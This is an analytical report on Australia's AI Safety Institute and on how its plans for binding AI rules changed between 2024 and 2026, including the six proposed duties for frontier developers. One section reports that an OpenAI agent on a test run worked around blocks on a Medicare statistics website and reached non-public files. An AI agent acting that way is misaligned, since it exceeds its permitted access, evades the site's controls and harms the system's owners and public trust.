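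Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November, a week before the National AI Plan, and the timing suggests a further motive. Officials described the institute in their brief as "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI", and the government, which was about to drop its proposed AI legislation, needed to show it was acting on safety. The Seoul Declaration gave ministers a good justification, but the domestic plan probably had more influence on the date.

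### How the institute works

The institute is a branch of the industry department. In a second brief, from February 2026, officials told Charlton that it is "not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop a release. This is much weaker than the ministers' announcement had implied, which said the institute would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The government did not announce a new AI safety regulator until November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

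The February brief divides the work among four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks follows new developments and looks for early signs of harm.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced systems and does related research.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government and tracks whether regulators act on the risks identified.

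The National AI Centre, which is responsible for encouraging businesses to adopt AI, passes the institute's findings on to industry and the public. The institute does not advise the public directly.

The government gave the institute $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the industry department's *Australian Government response* (2026) to the Senate committee. Press reports give slightly different totals. The permanent funding means that the institute does not have to seek renewed funding every few years, but also that the government does not plan for it to grow much.

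Kate Conroy, the institute's first head, started in May 2026. She is a philosopher and air force reservist who has worked mainly on the ethics of autonomous systems. She remains the Royal Australian Air Force's lead on responsible AI. According to ABC News (2026), she also co-wrote the framework for government use of AI that became the national standard in 2024. Paul Salmon, an expert in human factors and safety, became research lead in July. He had signed the campaigners' open letter the year before. Other staff have worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Ministers have not said how many people the institute employs.

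The institute opened later than planned. Ayres had expected it to be running "early in 2026", and officials meant to have in-house testing of frontier AI ready by 30 April. In late May, the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which covers an agreement with Britain, still described the institute as "currently being established". In mid-July, Charlton told a conference in Sydney that it was open and had begun testing frontier models with technical partners "in its first month of operations" (Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*). He did not name the models or give any results, so it is hard to judge how thorough the testing is.

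Besides the Gradient Institute's study of AI agents, Charlton described a project on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems at scale. CSIRO was leading the project with help from the institute and British partners, and Charlton expected results before the end of 2026.

### Agreements with AI companies

The institute has no legal powers, so it depends on companies for access to their models. Its website refers to memorandums of understanding with "frontier AI labs". The best documented is with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on 1 April 2026, before the institute had a head.

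The safety provisions in the *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) are short. The two sides intend to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks, and Anthropic will explore safety research with Australian universities. Most of the remaining text is about productivity, data centres, start-ups and the use of AI in government. The memorandum states that the parties did not intend it to have legal effect.

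Anthropic described the arrangement more concretely, saying it would share findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Joint evaluations would be valuable, but the memorandum does not mention them or give Australia access to models before their release. Good access helped the British institute become one of the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while the company was withholding the model from the public as too dangerous, and Australia has published no work of that kind.

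### Doubts about money, independence and focus

The first reactions were positive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, said "Bravo!", and the ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the safety institute a critical step. But the Coalition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said it "does not make up for Labor's dithering".

Most later criticism has been about funding. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Pocock compared the institute's budget with those of similar bodies overseas. Ayres replied that the investment was "substantial" and that the institute would "get stronger and better over time". The figures in Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* and Weatherall (2026), *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, work out at about $120 million a year for Britain, $11 million for Singapore and $10 million for Canada,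 compared with an average of $7.5 million for Australia. Per person, Australia spends about as much as Canada but far less than Britain or Singapore.

That answer is reasonable if the institute's main job is to advise regulators. It is less convincing for frontier testing, where costs don't shrink with a country's population. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the University of Queensland, warned at the outset that the institute would need money for computing as well as staff. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* proposes funding of up to $100 million a year, which would bring Australia close to the British level.

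The other concern is the institute's independence. The campaigners had asked for a "well-funded, independent body", and the government had also abandoned plans for a permanent AI advisory board meant to provide outside advice, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). Ayres told the Senate hearing that the British and Canadian institutes also sit inside government departments, and that he had "no apprehensions" about getting frank advice from his own.

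He is right about Britain and Canada, so being inside a department can't by itself disqualify the institute. But Ayres's department also seeks AI investment and promotes the use of AI, and the National AI Centre controls how most of the institute's findings reach the public. Sadler described much the same conflict to the Senate in 2024. A good test will be whether the institute publishes something critical of a company the government wants to attract.

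Experts also disagree about which risks the institute should study. Michael Noetel, also of the University of Queensland, wanted a leader focused on frontier AI with "credibility in Silicon Valley", because other parts of government already dealt with current harms. Conroy's background is in ethics and public policy, and she has said she will work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially to vulnerable people. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, stresses harms that Australians already face, such as scams, deepfakes and chatbots that isolate teenagers.

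Charlton argued that good policy "holds both horizons in view at once", but in the same speech he assigned most near-term harms to existing regulators and presented the institute as the government's way of understanding frontier AI. That division makes sense for an institute with about $7.5 million a year. Consumer, privacy and online safety regulators can already act on scams and deepfakes, while no other Australian agency has the job of testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

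## How far the summits shaped Australia's plans for binding AI rules

The summits gave Australian officials vocabulary and evidence for binding AI rules, but had little influence on whether the government decided to make any. Between 2024 and 2026 the government proposed mandatory rules, dropped them and then proposed different ones, while the Bletchley and Seoul texts stayed the same. An OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics website explains the latest proposal much better than the summits do, although ministers were already moving back towards regulation before they knew about the incident.

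### What the ministers in Seoul accepted

The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 is the closest thing to a call for regulation that Australia joined at the summits. In paragraph 1.2, the ministers recognised their role "to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which those risks would become severe.

This is much less than a promise to legislate. Recognising a role does not commit a minister to perform it by any date. "Frameworks" could mean an Act of Parliament, a voluntary standard or a policy of applying existing law. The ministers did not say that companies should face penalties or that each country needed a regulator. Their target date for the thresholds was the Paris summit, but governments announced none there.

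Paragraph 1.2 appears to require little more than that a government have some policy on frontier risk. Nearly everything Australia has done since is compatible with it, including dropping its own proposed law.

### The interim response of January 2024

Australia's debate about binding rules began before Bletchley. The government consulted on AI regulation from June to August 2023 and received more than 500 submissions. These called for guardrails on high-risk uses of AI and on powerful frontier models, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

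In January 2024, eleven weeks after the first summit, the Australian Government concluded in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that existing regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, particularly from high-risk applications and frontier models. It based this conclusion on public submissions, its own internal work, and international discussions such as those at Bletchley. This is the best evidence that a summit influenced Australian thinking about regulation, though the summit was only one of the three sources and the submissions had already made the same point.

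The document mentions Bletchley several more times. One guiding principle was that Australia would "be consistent with the Bletchley Declaration" and support global action on AI risks. The government also promised to "take forward the commitments it made" at Bletchley, such as the international scientific report, but it listed this promise under international actions. The commitment to consult on mandatory guardrails is in a different list and does not refer to the summit. Husic's press release, the industry department's *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, makes the same division and mentions the summit only in connection with further work with other countries.

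The government recognised only "the need to consider specific obligations" for frontier models. It noted that developers can build overseas models into applications in Australia.

### The mandatory guardrails

In September 2024 the government published a voluntary safety standard for businesses, along with a proposal to make most of it compulsory. The standard drew mainly on technical standards, especially those of the International Organization for Standardization and the US standards agency NIST. Consultation on the compulsory version ran for only four weeks, to 4 October (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

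The ten mandatory guardrails would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability, including who is responsible for compliance
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of data
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use
5. make sure people can control the system or intervene
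6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content
7. let affected people challenge how AI is used or what it decides
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. carry out assessments to show that they comply.

Whether a system counted as high-risk depended partly on how an organisation meant to use it, which does not work well for a model with thousands of possible uses. The department therefore proposed to cover all general-purpose models, defined as models that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. This definition covers far more than frontier AI. The department also asked whether a technical measure, such as the computing power used in training, would be a better test. This was the closest Australian policy came to the thresholds discussed in Seoul, though computing power is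 only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

The industry department's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out three ways to make the guardrails law: amending existing regulations sector by sector, passing framework legislation that would feed into other Acts, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy. Its authors used the summits to support three points:

- The guardrails would bring Australia closer to the EU, and to the approaches Canada and Britain were proposing. They described these governments as fellow signatories of the Bletchley Declaration.
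- Rules focused on the most advanced systems would build on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the pledges that companies made in Seoul.
- The interim International AI Safety Report reinforced the view of the government's expert group that AI needs a specific regulatory response.

The last of these points overstates what the source supports. The international report could support the department's description of AI as fast, opaque and increasingly autonomous, but it endorsed no policy, so the case for regulating had to come from the department and its advisers. The first point is fair, but it shows the department citing Bletchley to add credibility to its case, without arguing that the declaration required Australia to adopt guardrails.

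### Why the government dropped the guardrails in 2025

Husic lost the industry portfolio in May 2025 and argued from the backbench for a dedicated AI Act. Safety campaigners had asked for one in their open letter before the election.

Much of the campaigners' case came from the government's own documents. Officials had found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms, and that few Australian rules dealt with how companies develop AI. A discrimination regulator can act against an employer whose screening software rejects women, but only after the harm has happened, and the company that built the underlying model may be overseas and outside the case. The campaigners could also point out that voluntary commitments had already been rejected as insufficient in the government's consultations. A single Act would have put duties on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, and spared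 businesses from piecing together their obligations from a dozen amended laws.

In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, instead recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had reviewed existing laws for gaps, and treating AI-specific regulation as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that poorly designed rules would put some of that gain at risk.

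The best argument for this position is that most AI harms are familiar ones. Fraud and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses a chatbot, and adding a new Act to the existing ones could mean paying twice to comply with much the same duty. The general-purpose category was also so broad that it would have covered many modest models that pose no severe risk. Australia is a small market that imports most of its AI, so unusual local rules might have led developers to release products there late.

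The argument that guardrails would bring Australia into line with its international partners had weakened too. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, Britain had still not introduced the bill it had announced, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying some of the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Adopting the guardrails might now have put Australia ahead of its partners.

The government sided with the Commission in the National AI Plan that December. In the plan, it cited the scientific work that followed the summits as evidence of Australian leadership, and proposed no new duties for AI developers. It kept this position in its reply to the Senate inquiry, dated April 2026, where it said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026).

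The case for relying on existing laws is strong for everyday uses of AI but much weaker for frontier models, because no Australian regulator could order a foreign developer to submit a model for testing or to report problems with its behaviour. The government already knew about this gap, so it did not need a review of existing laws to identify it.

If the summits influenced the 2025 decision at all, they probably made legislation less likely. By the Paris summit, the mood had turned towards AI's benefits and away from regulation.

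### A return to binding rules in July 2026

Albanese announced the Australian Standards for AI in mid-July 2026. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* rightly called the change "significant", but the new rules mostly covered infrastructure and copyright. Large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full connection costs, cut consumption when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. Artists and journalists would keep control over whether companies could train AI on their work. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would carry out the plan, and legislation was expected in early 2027.

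The Prime Minister's announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, does not mention the summits. Its themes are sovereignty, energy bills and jobs. A separate set of safety priorities followed within days, and the ministers presented it as part of the National AI Plan. Henry Fraser (2026) wrote that these priorities included a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, AI safety at work, and rules for automated decisions by government. These are also mainly domestic concerns, and some are years old.

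Frontier risk was already on the agenda two months before the government learned of the Medicare breach. On 10 July, Andrew Charlton indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, and he named frontier risks as one of its two areas of concern, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

### The Medicare portal incident

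On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent on a test run got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website, while researching public spending on medicines. It worked around blocks on the site and reached both public and non-public files. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, OpenAI said that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached patients' personal details. The data has since been made public.

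The direct harm was therefore small, but the delay was more embarrassing. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI emailed the responsible department on 10 September, exactly twelve weeks after the breach, and that Albanese disclosed the breach later that month at the United Nations in New York. Not all of the delay was OpenAI's fault, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages showed delays in Canberra as well.

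The incident exposed the weakness in relying on existing laws. It was unclear whether the agent's access had broken any Australian law, according to an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

Pressure for new rules then built quickly. Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the breach was public. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Soon afterwards, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wrote to Albanese. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies, and it wanted companies to be allowed to train models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access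 to new models.

Albanese had also commissioned a rapid review, which the prime minister's department ran with security agencies, the Office of AI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting them was a limited commitment. The third, for example, was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Others concerned possible criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence.

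### The proposed duties and the Seoul texts

In a separate announcement the same day, the government went further and proposed legislation that would place six duties on frontier AI companies operating in Australia. It also proposed a regulator that could impose what Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) called "significant penalties". EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the six duties, most of which have a counterpart in the summit texts.

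| Proposed duty | Nearest summit text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manage serious risks from models | Seoul Ministerial Statement, paragraph 1.2 | The ministers recognised a role for governments; the duty falls on companies |
| Allow independent evaluation | Safety testing statement, Bletchley | The statement emphasised models developed in each government's own country; Australia would cover foreign developers |
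| Publish safety and security frameworks | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | The companies' pledge was voluntary |
| Keep security controls throughout development and deployment | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | The pledge was voluntary and concentrated on protecting unreleased models |
| Report incidents quickly | Seoul Statement of Intent | The leaders wanted cooperation on tracking incidents, not a duty to notify |
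| Follow updated standards as technology changes | None close | The summits set no standards that companies had to follow |

The outline most closely matches the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were signed by companies, not governments. Australia would in effect be turning promises that companies made in Seoul into law. The Ministerial Statement also covered thresholds for severe risk, but the government has not proposed any. The outline defines frontier companies only as developers of the most technologically advanced models, so the bill will need a more exact test.

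The duties also differ from the 2024 guardrails. They apply to a handful of companies instead of every developer and deployer of high-risk AI, so they would do little about a biased recruitment tool. Telling the government about incidents was not one of the ten guardrails, but it became one of the main demands after the Medicare breach.

### Whether the summits or the incident better explains the change

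The breach explains the policy change better than the summits do. The Associated Press reported that the regulator was a response to the breach, and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the new duties the same way. The timing and the emphasis on rapid reporting also fit this explanation. The summit texts were already political commitments throughout 2025, when the government decided against new legislation, so they can't by themselves explain why the policy later changed.

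Charlton's remarks in July show that the government was considering new powers before it knew about the breach of the statistics portal, so the breach probably made the rules arrive sooner and focus more on frontier companies. The breach also explains only some of the rules' content. It does not naturally lead to a duty to publish a safety framework, an idea that was already in circulation, partly because of the Seoul summit.

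Even here, the summits' influence may have been indirect. The EU already required developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Australian officials could have borrowed from either. These laws also make it hard to accept Albanese's description of Australia as "the first mover in this space", unless he meant only a dedicated national regulator.

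Two other international texts from late 2026 are less likely to have shaped Australia's plans. Albanese signed a joint leaders' statement in September, but it is a political statement and creates no duties for companies. On 9 November, the day before Albanese announced the regulator, six countries including France and Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Australia has not been confirmed as one of the six. The Paris Call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web (2026), so Australia's proposal is already stricter.

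The parliamentary committee delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, on 24 November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* lists a new safety regulator among the report's subjects. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* says the committee wants conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. The government has said it will consult before giving more detail on the six duties. When it announced the regulator, it did not give a date for that bill or the size of the penalties.
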